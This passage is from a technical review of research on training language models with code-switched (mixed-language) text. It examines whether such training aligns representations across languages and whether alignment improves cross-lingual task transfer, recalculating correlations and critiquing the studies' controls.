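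The studies differ in at least five ways that could matter.

| | Rooryck and colleagues | Huang, Pohlmann and Beinborn |
|---|---|---|
| Source of mixed text | Large language model | Home-made dictionary |
| Amount of switching | 25–45% of content words in a third of documents; half the sentences in another third | About 10% of words overall |
| Languages per model | Three | Two |
| Vectors compared | Hidden states, layers 6–11 | Averaged token embeddings |
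| Similarity measure | Cosine with CSLS | Plain cosine |

The choice of layer could explain part of the disagreement. Huang, Pohlmann and Beinborn say they examine the embedding layer and represent a sentence by the average of its token embeddings. This seems to mean that they used the input vectors, before any layer had taken the context into account. A sentence's vector would then be little more than an average of its words, which would help explain why their unmixed models found only 13.9% of the Dutch translations, compared with 78.5% in the middle and upper layers of Rooryck's unmixed models.

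In Rooryck and colleagues' models, mixing barely changed word vectors at the input and changed them most in the early layers after it, so a test at the input could miss most of an improvement. It is less clear why testing there would turn an improvement into a loss. The CSLS correction does not explain the disagreement either, because MEXA, which uses plain cosines, also rose sharply for Chinese in those models.

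The switching rate is unlikely to be the cause. When Rooryck's team used only word-level switching, they applied it to just a third of the documents. If about half of all words are content words, foreign insertions made up roughly 4 to 8% of that corpus, less than the 10% in the dictionary study. English–Chinese retrieval still reached 48.1%.

*Bringing Up a Bilingual BabyLM* (Zeng, Feng and Frank, 2026), a study of two-language models, suggests that an indirect link through a third language isn't necessary. Such a link might have helped Rooryck's models, since Dutch could connect English and Chinese, much as a shared third language did in the Othello experiments. Zeng and colleagues trained GPT-2 models on 100 million words of artificial dialogue between parents and children. Large language models wrote and translated the dialogues and produced the word-level switching. For sentence-level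 switching, a program alternated between the original sentences and their translations.

They measured word similarity instead of sentence retrieval, correlating the cosine similarity between English and Chinese word vectors with human ratings of how similar the two words' meanings are. The correlation was 0.25 or 0.30 in models that read each dialogue, or each speaker's dialogues, in a single language. It was 0.34 with sentence-level switching and 0.35 with word-level switching. The gains are modest and each figure averages only three models, but they show that mixing can help align English and Chinese without a third language.

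The most likely cause is the quality of the mixed text. A noisy dictionary does more harm when words have several possible translations and the two languages use different word orders. Chinese is also written without spaces between words, so the program has to work out where each word begins and ends. Huang, Pohlmann and Beinborn suggest that noise in the dictionary and the distance between the languages combined to cause the problem.

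Their grammar scores suggest a problem with the Chinese text in particular. ZhoBLiMP tests whether a model assigns a higher probability to a correct Chinese sentence than to an incorrect one, so guessing gives 50%. The unmixed models scored 76.0%, but the four mixed versions scored between 54.5% and 56.0%. Models that have barely learned Chinese grammar are unlikely to represent Chinese sentences well enough to match them with English ones.

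Mixing and noise normally do less damage than this. In Rooryck and colleagues' study, ZhoBLiMP scores were 76.0% without mixing and 76.9% with mixing in shuffled order. Even the models trained on text with random foreign words scored 72.5%. Zeng and colleagues' two-language models scored between 71% and 73% on the same test, with or without switching.

The damage in the dictionary study also seems too uniform to come from bad translations alone. In the versions with a declining switching rate, about half of the text had no switched words, including all of the text in the last quarter of training, yet these versions scored no better than the others. The learning rate was low by then, which would have limited any recovery. Alternatively, the program may have mishandled all Chinese text, switched or not. For example, if it split Chinese into words and rejoined them with spaces, the models would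 have trained on text that looked different from the test sentences. Huang, Pohlmann and Beinborn report no such fault, but it would explain why all four versions scored similarly.

The loss in Chinese is therefore weak evidence about whether mixing can align distant languages. It does show that a simple dictionary method that works for English and Dutch can fail badly for other languages, and that average cosine similarity between translations may rise even when the method fails.

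### What did the alignment do for task scores?

The BabyLM benchmark combines many tasks in all three languages. Some tasks compare the probabilities a model assigns to different sentences, without further training. Others fine-tune the model first, for instance to identify a text's topic. The table compares the average benchmark scores of Rooryck and colleagues' main models.

| Order of documents | Unmixed | Mixed | Difference |
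|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffled | 46.44 | 46.55 | +0.11 |
| Curriculum | 46.36 | 46.72 | +0.36 |

In shuffled order, the mixed models gained 60 points in English–Chinese retrieval but only 0.11 points on the benchmark, which was not statistically significant. With the curriculum, the benchmark gain was significant after a correction for multiple comparisons (*p* = 0.016), but the unmixed models did slightly worse with the curriculum than without it. The mixed curriculum models were not significantly better than the unmixed models in shuffled order (*p* = 0.41), so there is no firm evidence that the best mixed recipe improves on ordinary training.

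Averages can hide gains on individual tasks. Topic classification improved by 1.5 points in shuffled order and 1.9 with the curriculum. A test of English and Dutch grammar improved by 1.1 and 0.7 points, while a test of factual knowledge fell by 1.7 and 0.8. Many other tasks were too hard for such small models. Reading comprehension scores were between 21% and 24%, and guessing would give 25%, so that test was unlikely to detect better representations.

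With the other conditions included, we can check more broadly whether retrieval and benchmark scores rise together. Rooryck and colleagues don't calculate this relationship, but it can be calculated from their published averages. In the table below, *x* is English–Chinese retrieval and *y* is the benchmark score. Over the eight conditions, *x* averages 32.75 and *y* averages 46.50.

| Condition | *x* | *y* | *x* − 32.75 | *y* − 46.50 | Product |
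|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmixed, shuffled | 5.4 | 46.44 | −27.35 | −0.06 | 1.64 |
| Mixed, shuffled | 65.5 | 46.55 | 32.75 | 0.05 | 1.64 |
| Unmixed, curriculum | 5.5 | 46.36 | −27.25 | −0.14 | 3.82 |
| Mixed, curriculum | 61.4 | 46.72 | 28.65 | 0.22 | 6.30 |
| Word-level only | 48.1 | 46.59 | 15.35 | 0.09 | 1.38 |
| Sentence-level only | 46.6 | 46.70 | 13.85 | 0.20 | 2.77 |
| Appended translations | 25.3 | 46.56 | −7.45 | 0.06 | −0.45 |
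| Random foreign words | 4.2 | 46.08 | −28.55 | −0.42 | 11.99 |

The products add up to 29.1. The squares of the fourth column add up to 4,682 and those of the fifth to 0.302. This gives:

correlation = 29.1 / √(4,682 × 0.302) ≈ 0.77

slope = 29.1 / 4,682 ≈ 0.0062 benchmark points per point of retrieval

Conditions with better retrieval therefore tended to have better benchmark scores, but only slightly. At this slope, a 60-point difference in retrieval corresponds to a difference of about 0.4 benchmark points. Models in the same condition varied by about as much, with standard deviations between 0.24 and 0.47.

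The condition with random foreign words strongly affects the slope. Without it, the correlation is still 0.79, but a 60-point difference in retrieval corresponds to a difference of only 0.25 benchmark points. Eight conditions are also too few to estimate the correlation precisely. Even if they counted as independent, a 95% confidence interval for the correlation across all eight would run from about 0.15 to 0.96.

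The correlation doesn't show that alignment caused the better scores, either. The models with the best retrieval ranked only fifth on the benchmark. Models trained on appended translations scored practically the same, though their retrieval was 40 points lower. Coherent mixed text and translations might improve a model's general knowledge of each language and also align its languages, without one effect causing the other.

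The task gains in Huang, Pohlmann and Beinborn's study look larger but depend heavily on one test. When any word could be switched, at a constant rate, Dutch scores after fine-tuning rose by an average of 5.2 points over seven tasks. Topic classification rose from 39.8% to 72.2%, which accounts for 4.6 of those points. The unmixed models' 39.8% is oddly low, since Rooryck and colleagues' unmixed models reached 67.7% on the Dutch version of the same test after training on less Dutch. Fine-tuning may have failed in some of the three unmixed models, which would greatly lower their average.

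English topic classification shows even more clearly that these gains don't depend on alignment. In the English–Chinese models, the same kind of mixing raised the classification score from 36.8% to 76.8%, while the score for retrieval between the two languages fell by half.

### Tasks that stay within one language

The benchmark hardly tests cross-lingual transfer, so the weak link between retrieval and benchmark scores is little evidence that alignment fails to help transfer. Rooryck and colleagues fine-tuned each classification model on examples in one language and tested it in that same language. A model can learn to label Chinese texts by topic from Chinese examples without representing Chinese and English similarly. Alignment might still help indirectly if the model learned some facts or concepts from English during pretraining.

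The benchmark's "zero-shot" tasks don't test cross-lingual transfer either. In BabyLM, "zero-shot" means only that the model isn't fine-tuned before it compares sentences, which are usually in the same language.

In Rooryck's fine-tuning tests, the models trained on all three languages together only for part-of-speech tagging, so English examples could have helped with Chinese. In shuffled order, mixing raised Chinese accuracy from 89.7% to 90.6% and changed English and Dutch by 0.2 points or less. But the gains in the control conditions don't follow alignment. Models with only sentence-level switching reached 89.9%, while models that had read random foreign words reached 90.0% despite having almost no alignment between English and Chinese. Because the models also had Chinese training examples, even this test doesn't measure how well they would have tagged Chinese after learning the task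 from English alone.

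## Does the effect hold in larger language models?

Rooryck and colleagues measured a 60-point gain in English–Chinese retrieval in models with about 98 million parameters. Other researchers have tried code-switched training on models with 1.35 to 8 billion parameters, which are still small compared with the leading chatbots. Two of these studies found that representations of different languages were closer together in models trained on code-switched text than in a control. Most of the others report better answers and infer from them that alignment improved.

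### Taking the mixed text out of a web corpus

Ordinary web text already mixes languages, so researchers can study the effect of mixing by removing it. In *Investigating and Scaling up Code-Switching for Multilingual Language Model Pre-Training*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) trained 1.5-billion-parameter models from scratch on 60 billion tokens of English and 600 million of Chinese. The 100-to-1 ratio imitates the imbalance between languages in typical training data.

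The study found both languages in 0.4% of the English documents and in about half of the Chinese ones, where the English was mostly single words such as "Microsoft". It distinguished replacements, in which foreign text takes the place of the original, from annotations, in which a translation follows the original in parentheses.

For one model, the researchers replaced every mixed document with a new document in a single language. For a control model, they kept the mixed documents and replaced unmixed documents with the new ones. The table shows the results for Chinese. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text. A perplexity of 40 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 40 equally likely tokens.

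| Training text | MEXA, English–Chinese | Accuracy on two Chinese tests | Perplexity on Chinese Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.66 | 36.9% | 41.2 |
| Control | 0.66 | 37.9% | 40.5 |
| No mixed documents | 0.43 | 32.8% | 66.0 |

Removing the mixed documents cut the alignment score by a third. The control rules out that the fresh documents were worse. But a Chinese document that contains English words is more likely to be about software, medicine or foreign companies, so removing these documents also removed text on subjects that English text covers. The rise in perplexity is even harder to interpret, because Chinese Wikipedia often gives foreign names in Latin letters. A model that has hardly seen such letters in Chinese text will predict them badly whether or not its languages are aligned. A stricter control would keep the mixed documents and translate their English words into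 Chinese.

### Is mixed text worth twenty times as much monolingual text?

Wang and colleagues then added synthetic mixing to a fifth of the English documents, using a method they call SynCS. A translation model translated whole sentences, and a small language model, fine-tuned on examples from GPT-4o-mini, switched individual words. For comparison, they trained another model with extra Chinese documents from the same source as before, so these also contained some natural mixing.

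| Added to the original corpus | New Chinese tokens | Average accuracy on 12 Chinese tests | Perplexity on Chinese Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 41.4% | 41.2 |
| Chinese documents | 2,000 million | 43.0% | 29.0 |
| Word replacements in English text | 100 million | 43.1% | 38.5 |
| Word replacements in English text | 2,000 million | 44.9% | 35.0 |
| Word and sentence replacements, half each | 2,000 million | 45.7% | 34.1 |

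The claim that synthetic mixing matches 20 times as much monolingual text comes from the second and third rows. The ratio is large, but the gain was small. Adding 2,000 million tokens of Chinese documents raised accuracy by only 1.6 points, so any method that gained 1.7 points from 100 million tokens would look 20 times as efficient. The claim also fails for perplexity, where the Chinese documents did far better.

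The comparison at equal amounts is more informative. In that comparison, the best mixture beat the Chinese documents by 2.7 points. More than a third of that difference comes from one test, ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, where accuracy was 45.0% with the extra Chinese documents and 56.8% with the best mixture. The inserted Chinese was translated from English educational web pages, and the researchers also had ARC-Easy translated from English, so the mixed text may simply have taught the model the test's vocabulary. Adding whole translated documents would have tested this, much as the appended translations did in the small-model experiments.

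The hidden states are better evidence that mixing had a further effect. The model trained on the best mixture had a higher MEXA score than the original model at every layer, especially the early and late ones. Training on extra Chinese documents raised the score less. In plots of middle-layer hidden states, the two languages visibly blended after training on English text with replacements, but stayed almost as separate as before after training with annotations.

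This difference between replacements and annotations fits the idea that words align because they share contexts. In "a dragon dance (舞龙)", the model can use the English phrase to help predict what follows and largely ignore the Chinese. If the Chinese phrase replaces the English one, the model has to use the Chinese. Wang and colleagues offer a similar explanation.

They also tested zero-shot cross-lingual transfer directly, by fine-tuning the models on only the English part of XNLI. The model trained on the best mixture then scored 70.8% in Chinese, compared with 67.3% for the model trained on extra Chinese documents. Both scored about 80.4% in English, so the advantage was specific to Chinese.

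In a further experiment, they divided the new text among Chinese, Romanian and Bengali. Average accuracy on two tests was higher with mixing than with the same amount of extra monolingual text, by 3.3 points in Chinese, 2.8 in Romanian and 0.7 in Bengali. The Bengali scores were about 30%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing. English accuracy was two points lower than with the original corpus, a drop that had not appeared with Chinese alone.

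### A removal experiment with European languages

Shao, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Mixed-Language Documents for Multilingual Large Language Model Pretraining*, also removed mixed documents from web text, but found that this had much less effect outside translation. Their 1.35-billion-parameter models were each trained on 60 billion tokens of English and 60 billion of German, Spanish or French.

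Bilingual documents made up about 2% of the text. Of these, 14% were parallel documents, such as a thesis with its abstract in two languages. Another 72% were what Shao and colleagues call code-switching documents, in which the passages in each language are related but aren't translations of each other, as when an English article quotes a French song. In the rest, the passages were unrelated, as when a French notice about Flash Player appears on an English page.

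For each language pair, they trained four models: one on all the documents, one without any bilingual documents, one with only the parallel documents added back, and one with only the code-switching documents added back. The table shows each model's BLEU score, averaged over both translation directions. BLEU measures translation quality from 0 to 100 by how much a translation's wording overlaps with that of a human translation.

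| Language paired with English | All documents | No bilingual documents | Parallel restored | Code-switching restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 20.4 | 9.8 | 19.2 | 9.8 |
| Spanish | 19.6 | 7.5 | 18.7 | 13.7 |
| French | 27.0 | 13.7 | 25.8 | 18.1 |

Parallel documents restored nearly all of the lost translation quality. Code-switching documents recovered about half of the loss in Spanish and a third in French. Shao and colleagues describe their contribution as minimal, which is true only for German. The published overall averages also understate it. They rise from 9.8 without bilingual documents to 12.4 with code-switching restored, but the published scores for the six translation directions average 10.3 and 13.8.

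BLEU is also a poor guide to alignment here, because much of the failure was in choosing the output language. When asked to translate into German, the model trained without bilingual documents produced German only 44% of the time, compared with 87% for the model trained on all the data.

Scores on tests of reasoning and understanding changed little in any condition. Most of these tests use only one language, for which the models had plenty of text, and some were too hard to show a difference between models. On the German version of ARC, for example, every model scored between 22.9% and 25.2%, about the level of guessing. Two tests asked questions in one language about passages in another. Restoring code-switching documents raised the score on one of them, XQuAD, from 27.5 to 29.5, but lowered it on the other, MLQA, from 23.2 to 19.7.

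Shao and colleagues also measured hidden states, using 3,000 parallel sentences and 2,000 word pairs. Here is the retrieval P@1 at two layers of the 24-layer models.

| Layer | Sentences, all documents | Sentences, no bilingual documents | Words, all documents | Words, no bilingual documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 60.6% | 55.9% | 40.7% | 19.7% |
| 12 | 93.7% | 92.5% | 68.7% | 55.1% |

Sentences aligned well without any bilingual documents, but words aligned noticeably worse. Shao and colleagues report these scores only for models trained with all the bilingual documents or none, so the worse word alignment could come from removing the parallel documents, the code-switching documents or both. They released their models, so this is easy to check.

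### Do the two removal experiments contradict each other?

Removing mixed documents cut MEXA from 0.66 to 0.43 in one study, while in the other it cut sentence retrieval at layer 12 by about one point. The two measures are too closely related for the difference between them to explain such a gap.

A more likely reason is that the studies removed different things. Wang and colleagues looked for any passage that combined English and Chinese, even a single English word. Shao and colleagues first estimated the share *p* of each document's text that was in the second language, then calculated the entropy:

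*H* = −*p* ln *p* − (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *p*)

They examined a document further only if *H* was above 0.1, which happens when *p* reaches about 2%, so a French article that mentions an English product once or twice would usually stay in their "monolingual" corpus. That corpus probably kept much of the kind of word-level mixing that made up most of the mixed Chinese text in the SynCS study.

The studies' languages also differed in how much text was available and how much they resemble English. A model with 60 billion tokens of French can learn French well from that text alone, and French shares its script and thousands of words with English. Chinese shares far fewer words with English, but a model with only 600 million tokens of Chinese has much more to gain from English. Because the studies differ in all these respects, they can't show which one matters most. An English–Chinese removal experiment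 with equal amounts of each language would help.

The results are therefore compatible, but Shao's count against the broad claim by Wang and colleagues that code-switching is key to multilingual ability, because European languages with plenty of text evidently align at the sentence level without much of it. Shao's results are only weak evidence about synthetic code-switching, which replaces words and sentences with their translations much more often than web authors do. The code-switching documents that Shao's group restored made up only about 1 to 2% of the corpus, and the two languages in each document mostly expressed different content.

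### Hidden states after reinforcement learning

The most recent measurement comes from a later stage of training. *From Unverifiable Domain Text to Cross-Lingual RLVR via Code-Switched Task Synthesis* (2026) describes training SmolLM3-3B, a model with 3 billion parameters, on tasks that mix English and Korean. RLVR stands for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which the model attempts problems and a program checks its answers and rewards the correct ones.

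To measure alignment, the researchers gave the model the same cybersecurity questions in English and Korean and compared its hidden states at the marker that opens its reasoning, before it had written any. In the middle and upper layers, the hidden states for matching questions were more similar after code-switched training than in the versions trained without switching. One of those versions had also learned from both languages, so exposure to Korean and English alone does not explain the difference.

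Similarity rose in the middle layers of every version, and the researchers conclude that mixing strengthened an existing alignment, as Rooryck and colleagues had concluded for much smaller models. The evidence covers only one language pair, one subject and one token. That token comes just before the model starts to reason, so its hidden state may mostly reflect how the model begins an answer. The greater similarity shows better alignment only if the hidden states for unrelated questions did not also become more similar.

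### Evidence from better answers

Yoo, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Code-Switching Curriculum Learning for Multilingual Transfer in LLMs*, used code-switched text to improve the Korean of existing models. They continued the pretraining of Qwen 2 7B in three stages of a billion tokens each. The first used word-level switching, which GPT-4o produced from parallel sentences. The second alternated English and Korean sentences without repeating their content, and the third used equal amounts of unmixed Korean and English.

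On K-MMLU, a Korean exam-style test, the original model scored 46.5%. Continued pretraining on unmixed Korean and English raised the score to 49.8%, and the three-stage curriculum raised it to 54.1%. English scores fell by about the same amount with either method. In smaller models, the curriculum also beat unmixed training for Japanese and Indonesian, and for Korean in models from two other families.

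The curriculum's extra stages make it hard to tell how much of this gain comes from mixing. Yoo and colleagues separated the stages in a model with 1.5 billion parameters, with these results on K-MMLU:

| Further training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 27.9% |
| Unmixed Korean and English | 29.0% |
| Word-level switching only | 37.8% |
| Sentence-level switching only | 34.7% |
| All three kinds in random order | 38.5% |
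| All three kinds in stages | 39.1% |

Word-level switching alone produced most of the gain, and the order of the stages added little. GPT-4o wrote the word-level text, so the model might have benefited from GPT-4o's knowledge of Korean. But the sentence-level corpus also helped a great deal, and it was made only by rearranging existing parallel sentences, though these may have been better training text than the unmixed documents. The advantage in Korean narrowed when the researchers increased the unmixed text from 1 billion to 8 billion tokens, which suggests that mixing is most useful when text is scarce.

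Yoo and colleagues infer better alignment from consistency, the share of questions the model answers correctly in both English and Korean. This share can rise simply because Korean accuracy rises. If success in the two languages were independent, the expected share would be the product of the two accuracies. The last column of the table gives this product, calculated from their published percentages for the 7B model.

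| Model | English correct | Korean correct | Both correct | Expected if unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 68.3% | 61.0% | 41.6% | 41.7% |
| Unmixed training | 66.7% | 65.0% | 44.3% | 43.4% |
| Curriculum | 67.0% | 66.5% | 46.4% | 44.6% |

The curriculum model's share of questions answered correctly in both languages was 2.1 points higher than that of the model with unmixed training, but 1.2 of those points follow from its higher accuracy, leaving 0.9 as possible evidence of closer alignment. The original model's result is also odd, because hard questions should be hard in both languages, so even a poorly aligned model should exceed the figure expected if its answers in the two languages were unrelated.

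A small safety test by the same group showed equally modest differences. In the 1.5B model, attacks in Korean succeeded 34.1% of the time after the curriculum and 34.8% after unmixed training. Attacks in English succeeded slightly more often after the curriculum, at 27.0% compared with 26.3%. Neither kind of training used code-switched safety examples.

Instruction tuning needs much less text. In *Beyond Bilingual Transfer*, Asano, Baek and Yamasaki (2026) fine-tuned Gemma-2-2B on 200,000 reading-comprehension questions in English, Japanese, Korean and Chinese. In the mixed-language version of the data, the sentences of a passage, the question and the answer options came from different translations of the same example. The control used the same number of examples, each in one language.

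With all four languages, the mixed version averaged 78.1% accuracy on Belebele, another reading-comprehension test, and the control averaged 73.5%, over three runs each. With English and one other language, the advantage shrank to between 0.4 and 1.8 points. In Qwen2-1.5B, the effect of mixing three or four languages ranged from a loss of 0.1 points to a gain of 0.8.

Alignment probably doesn't explain the gains in Gemma. With four languages, English improved by 4.9 points, slightly more than any of the others. If mixing mainly helped the model apply its English ability to other languages, English should have gained least. Reading a passage in several languages may instead be a harder exercise that teaches the task better. The control may also have been at a disadvantage, because Asano and colleagues arranged its examples in blocks by language, starting with English. If training followed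 that order, the model may have forgotten some of what it learned from the earlier blocks.

Several of the SynCS researchers have also applied language mixing to a model's reasoning. Models often reason in English even when the question is in another language. In *Efficient Multilingual Reasoning Transfer via Progressive Code-Switching*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried to change this gradually in Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. They translated 30% of the steps in English solutions to maths problems into French, Portuguese, Japanese, Korean or Thai, and fine-tuned the models on these mixed-language solutions.

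Reinforcement learning then raised the share of steps in the target language. A correct answer earned a reward of 1, plus 0.1 if it met a required share. That requirement started at 10%. At each regular check, it rose by 10 percentage points if at least 90% of correct answers met it, up to a limit of 95%.

On the maths part of MMLU-ProX, a multilingual test, the 8B model gave answers that were both correct and reasoned in the target language 77.1% of the time, compared with 74.2% for the best competing method. The difference was much larger with the 4B model, at 71.0% against 52.5%. A version that rewarded every increase in target-language steps from the start was less accurate throughout training, so the gradual schedule seems to matter.

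Those scores combine accuracy with choice of language. On accuracy alone, the progressive method averaged 79.0% over the five languages, below the 81.2% of an 8B model that was rewarded only for correct answers and reasoned mostly in English. Moving the reasoning out of English therefore still lowered accuracy, which we wouldn't expect if the model could reason equally well in all of them. The competing methods also began from different fine-tuning data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of mixing languages. *Think Multilingual, Not Harder* (2026) describes a useful way to isolate it, by comparing reasoning in which a strong model chose where to switch languages with reasoning switched at random.

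### Mixing languages in the prompt

Mixed text can also affect hidden states without any training. In *Gradual Code-Switching as Inference-Time Cross-Lingual Representational Alignment for LLMs*, Yoo, Jin and colleagues (2025) put five worked examples in the prompt, each moving from the user's language to English in steps of 25%. They also told the model to translate the new question in the same gradual way. This raised Qwen3-32B's accuracy on a general-knowledge test, averaged over French, Korean and Yoruba, to 76.8%, from 74.5% when the model was told to translate the question directly.

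In a two-dimensional plot, the hidden states for Korean questions moved closer to those for the English versions. The model's weights stayed the same, so the shift lasts only as long as the prompt. The result shows that a large model can process Korean more like English given the right context, but not that training on mixed text would make the change permanent.

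## Does closer alignment predict better transfer of task performance?

Several of the studies of larger models inferred closer alignment from better answers, which assumes that alignment and task performance are related. Across languages and models, they usually are, and correlations between alignment and transfer are often above 0.8. But when researchers deliberately increase alignment, task scores often stay the same and sometimes fall. Alignment can therefore predict transfer well without causing it.

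### How strong are the correlations?

Deshpande and colleagues measured the link between alignment and transfer in small masked-word models, each trained on a natural language and an altered copy of it. In this experiment, every word piece in the copy had a new form, so each had exactly one counterpart in the original language. They scored alignment as the share of word pieces whose counterpart was their nearest neighbour among the other language's input vectors. They again measured transfer as the gap between models fine-tuned on the original language and on the copy.

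Models with better-aligned input vectors transferred better. The rank correlation between alignment and transfer, which depends on the order of the scores and not their size, was 0.94 on XNLI, 0.93 on recognising names and 0.89 on labelling parts of speech. These high correlations come from only six kinds of setting, three changes in word order and three ways of choosing the training text. They also cover only input vectors, and artificial languages whose words match one to one.

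Natural languages show a similar but weaker pattern. Wang and colleagues studied copies of three versions of BLOOM saved at different points in pretraining. They measured alignment as the overlap between two languages in the 50 hidden-state dimensions that best encode a grammatical feature. They fine-tuned each copy on English and tested it in other languages. The table shows the correlations between overlap and transfer, first with both averaged over languages, then with each pairing of English and another language as a separate data point.

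| Model size | XNLI, averages | XNLI, separate pairs | Parts of speech, averages | Parts of speech, separate pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 560 million | 0.81 | 0.57 | 0.94 | 0.61 |
| 1.1 billion | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.83 | 0.64 |
| 1.7 billion | 0.40 | 0.57 | 0.26 | 0.53 |

The averages are based on only six, eight and four saved copies, so the low figures for the largest model are weak evidence. The separate pairs give more consistent results. But each saved copy supplies one point per language, and those points tend to rise and fall together, so they provide less independent evidence than their number suggests.

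Huang and colleagues compared languages within each of nine finished models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. Their score, NeuronXA, applies the MEXA test to which internal units are active instead of to hidden states. After fine-tuning on English, the models did better on XNLI in languages with a higher score against English, with an average correlation of 0.93. On BMLAMA-53, which tests whether a model can apply factual knowledge across languages, the average correlation was 0.77. The corresponding correlations for MEXA were 0.84 and 0.75.

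How well alignment predicts transfer also depends on the alignment measure. When Huang and colleagues compared six measures on seven of the models, CKA predicted transfer worst, with an average correlation of 0.68, compared with 0.81 to 0.86 for the other five. These comparisons used 100 sentence pairs, and CKA's upward bias on small samples may have hidden some of the differences between languages.

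A model can also pick up a task from worked examples in its prompt, without any fine-tuning. *When English Isn't the Best Teacher* (Philippy, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested this across languages with six models of up to 4 billion parameters, using seven benchmarks and up to 18 languages. Each prompt contained four examples in one language and a question in another. Performance on a language pair correlated much more strongly with the CKA between the model's last-layer representations of the two languages than with the languages' similarity in grammar, ancestry or sound. The strength of the correlation varied with the task and the model.

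### Why similarity can harm writing

Whether closer alignment goes with better or worse transfer seems to depend on the task. Li and Murray (2023), in *Why Does Zero-Shot Cross-Lingual Generation Fail?*, fine-tuned mT5, a multilingual encoder-decoder model, and measured alignment as the average cosine similarity of 512 parallel sentences. For German, French, Chinese and Spanish, greater similarity to English went with better transfer in two classification tasks (labelling parts of speech and recognising paraphrases) but worse transfer in three writing tasks (summarising, completing stories and writing titles).

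Li and Murray explain the difference by how often a sentence and its translation need the same output. For *n* parallel sentences, they define the label overlap as:

*d* = (1/*n*) × the number of sentences whose correct output is the same in both languages

In sentiment classification, "I am happy" and "Je suis content" need the same label, so *d* is 100%. If the model gives the two sentences identical vectors, a classifier that is right about the English one will also be right about the French one. A summary of a French text, however, has to be in French. In the summarising dataset, *d* was only 0.13% across five languages, and most of the matches were numbers and names. If a decoder fine-tuned on English receives identical vectors for an English text and a French one, it will write the same English summary for both.

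Finding a question's answer in a passage falls between these cases, because many answers look the same in any language. In the dataset Li and Murray used, half the answers were mainly numbers, such as dates.

Li and Murray also tried to reduce the problem by fine-tuning on two languages. Fine-tuning on English alone made the model's representations of different languages more similar as training went on, even in the summarising task. Adding a second language limited this increase, cut wrong-language outputs by 68%, and raised ROUGE-L, which measures a text's overlap with a reference, by 1.5 points on average. This is better evidence than the correlations because it comes from changing the training and observing the result. But a second language also directly teaches the model that the output language can vary, which may matter more than the change in similarity.

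The correlations are weak evidence because each compares only four languages. Li and Murray also used plain average cosine similarity, so some of its rise during fine-tuning could have come from all the vectors pointing in more similar directions.

Alignment doesn't harm every kind of text generation. When Huang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to translate between English and Icelandic, alignment and translation quality tended to rise together, with correlations of 0.96 and 0.93 on two quality scores. A translation model trains on both languages and has information about which one to produce. A decoder can also represent meanings similarly across languages in its middle layers and still separate the languages near its output. The harm therefore probably comes from losing information about which language to use, which a model can keep while aligning meanings.

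### One cause behind both

Alignment and transfer can be highly correlated even if alignment has no effect on transfer. In this invented example, a model was trained on plenty of text in languages A to D and little in languages E to H.

| | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval P@1 with English | 80% | 80% | 90% | 90% | 20% | 20% | 30% | 30% |
| Task accuracy | 70% | 80% | 70% | 80% | 40% | 50% | 40% | 50% |

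The correlation between retrieval and accuracy is 0.94 across all eight languages, but zero both among the four with plenty of text and among the other four. More text improves both scores, but once we know how much text a language has, its retrieval score doesn't help us predict its accuracy any better.

Real data has the same structure. In Llama 3.1 8B, Huang and colleagues found that English sentences retrieved the right translation 90.1% of the time in 68 well-resourced languages but only 50.7% of the time in 135 others. They attribute the gap to the amount of training data. Their alignment score also had an average correlation of 0.96 with performance on three standard multilingual benchmarks, measured without any fine-tuning on English. A correlation this high suggests that the alignment score partly reflects how well a model knows a language in general.

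A partial correlation estimates how much of a relationship remains after allowing for a third factor. If *A* is alignment, *T* is transfer and *D* is the amount of training text, it is:

*r<sub>AT·D</sub>* = (*r<sub>AT</sub>* − *r<sub>AD</sub>r<sub>TD</sub>*) / √((1 − *r<sub>AD</sub>*²)(1 − *r<sub>TD</sub>*²))

Huang and colleagues' average correlation between NeuronXA alignment scores and transfer, over XNLI and BMLAMA-53, is 0.85. They don't adjust for the amount of training text, so we can't tell from the 0.85 how much alignment itself contributes. If, hypothetically, alignment and transfer each had a correlation of 0.9 with the amount of text, that alone would produce a correlation of 0.81 between them. The partial correlation would then be (0.85 − 0.81) / 0.19, or about 0.2. The real correlations with the amount of text may be lower than 0.9, which would change this estimate.

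Something other than training text can also affect both alignment and transfer. When the overlap between languages collapsed in the two smaller versions of BLOOM, transfer fell to roughly the level of guessing, but performance in English also got worse. Something had damaged each model as a whole, and that would have lowered its scores in other languages whether or not they were aligned with English.

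Deshpande and colleagues used the same amount of text for each language, so differences in quantity can't explain their result. But they varied word order and the source of the text, and either could have affected alignment and transfer separately. For example, a model that has learned to process English in one order may perform poorly on the reverse order for reasons unrelated to its input vectors.

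In Philippy and colleagues' study, models did best on English questions and much worse on Swahili, Telugu and Bengali ones. A well-resourced language may have both easier questions and a higher CKA with other languages, which would make CKA correlate with scores whatever language the examples were in. CKA is also the same in both directions, so it can't predict whether Thai examples help more with English questions than English examples help with Thai ones.

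Philippy and colleagues report that languages that score well as the language of the question do badly as the language of the examples (a correlation of −0.93), but their scoring method nearly guarantees this result. They score a language's examples by averaging the results on questions in every other language. The average for English therefore leaves out the easiest questions, which are those in English, while the average for Telugu leaves out some of the hardest. English examples would look worse than Telugu examples even if the language of the examples made no difference. A fairer test of alignment would keep the language of the question fixed and check whether examples in better-aligned languages lead to better answers.

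Despite these problems, developers can use alignment scores to predict where transfer will fail, whatever the reason, and so decide which languages to collect labelled data for. But the correlations can't show that raising alignment would prevent the failures.

### Early attempts to align models on purpose

Researchers can test this directly by raising a model's alignment and measuring whether transfer improves. Cao, Kitaev and Klein did this in *Multilingual Alignment of Contextual Word Representations* (2020) by pulling together an encoder's representations of matching words in machine-translated sentence pairs. Deshpande and colleagues put the gain at 2 points on XNLI, which they call significant but small. They suspect that alignment would help more during pretraining than afterwards. As partial support, they cite DICT-MLM, a 2020 method that trains a model to predict translations of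 hidden words and that improved transfer on several tasks.

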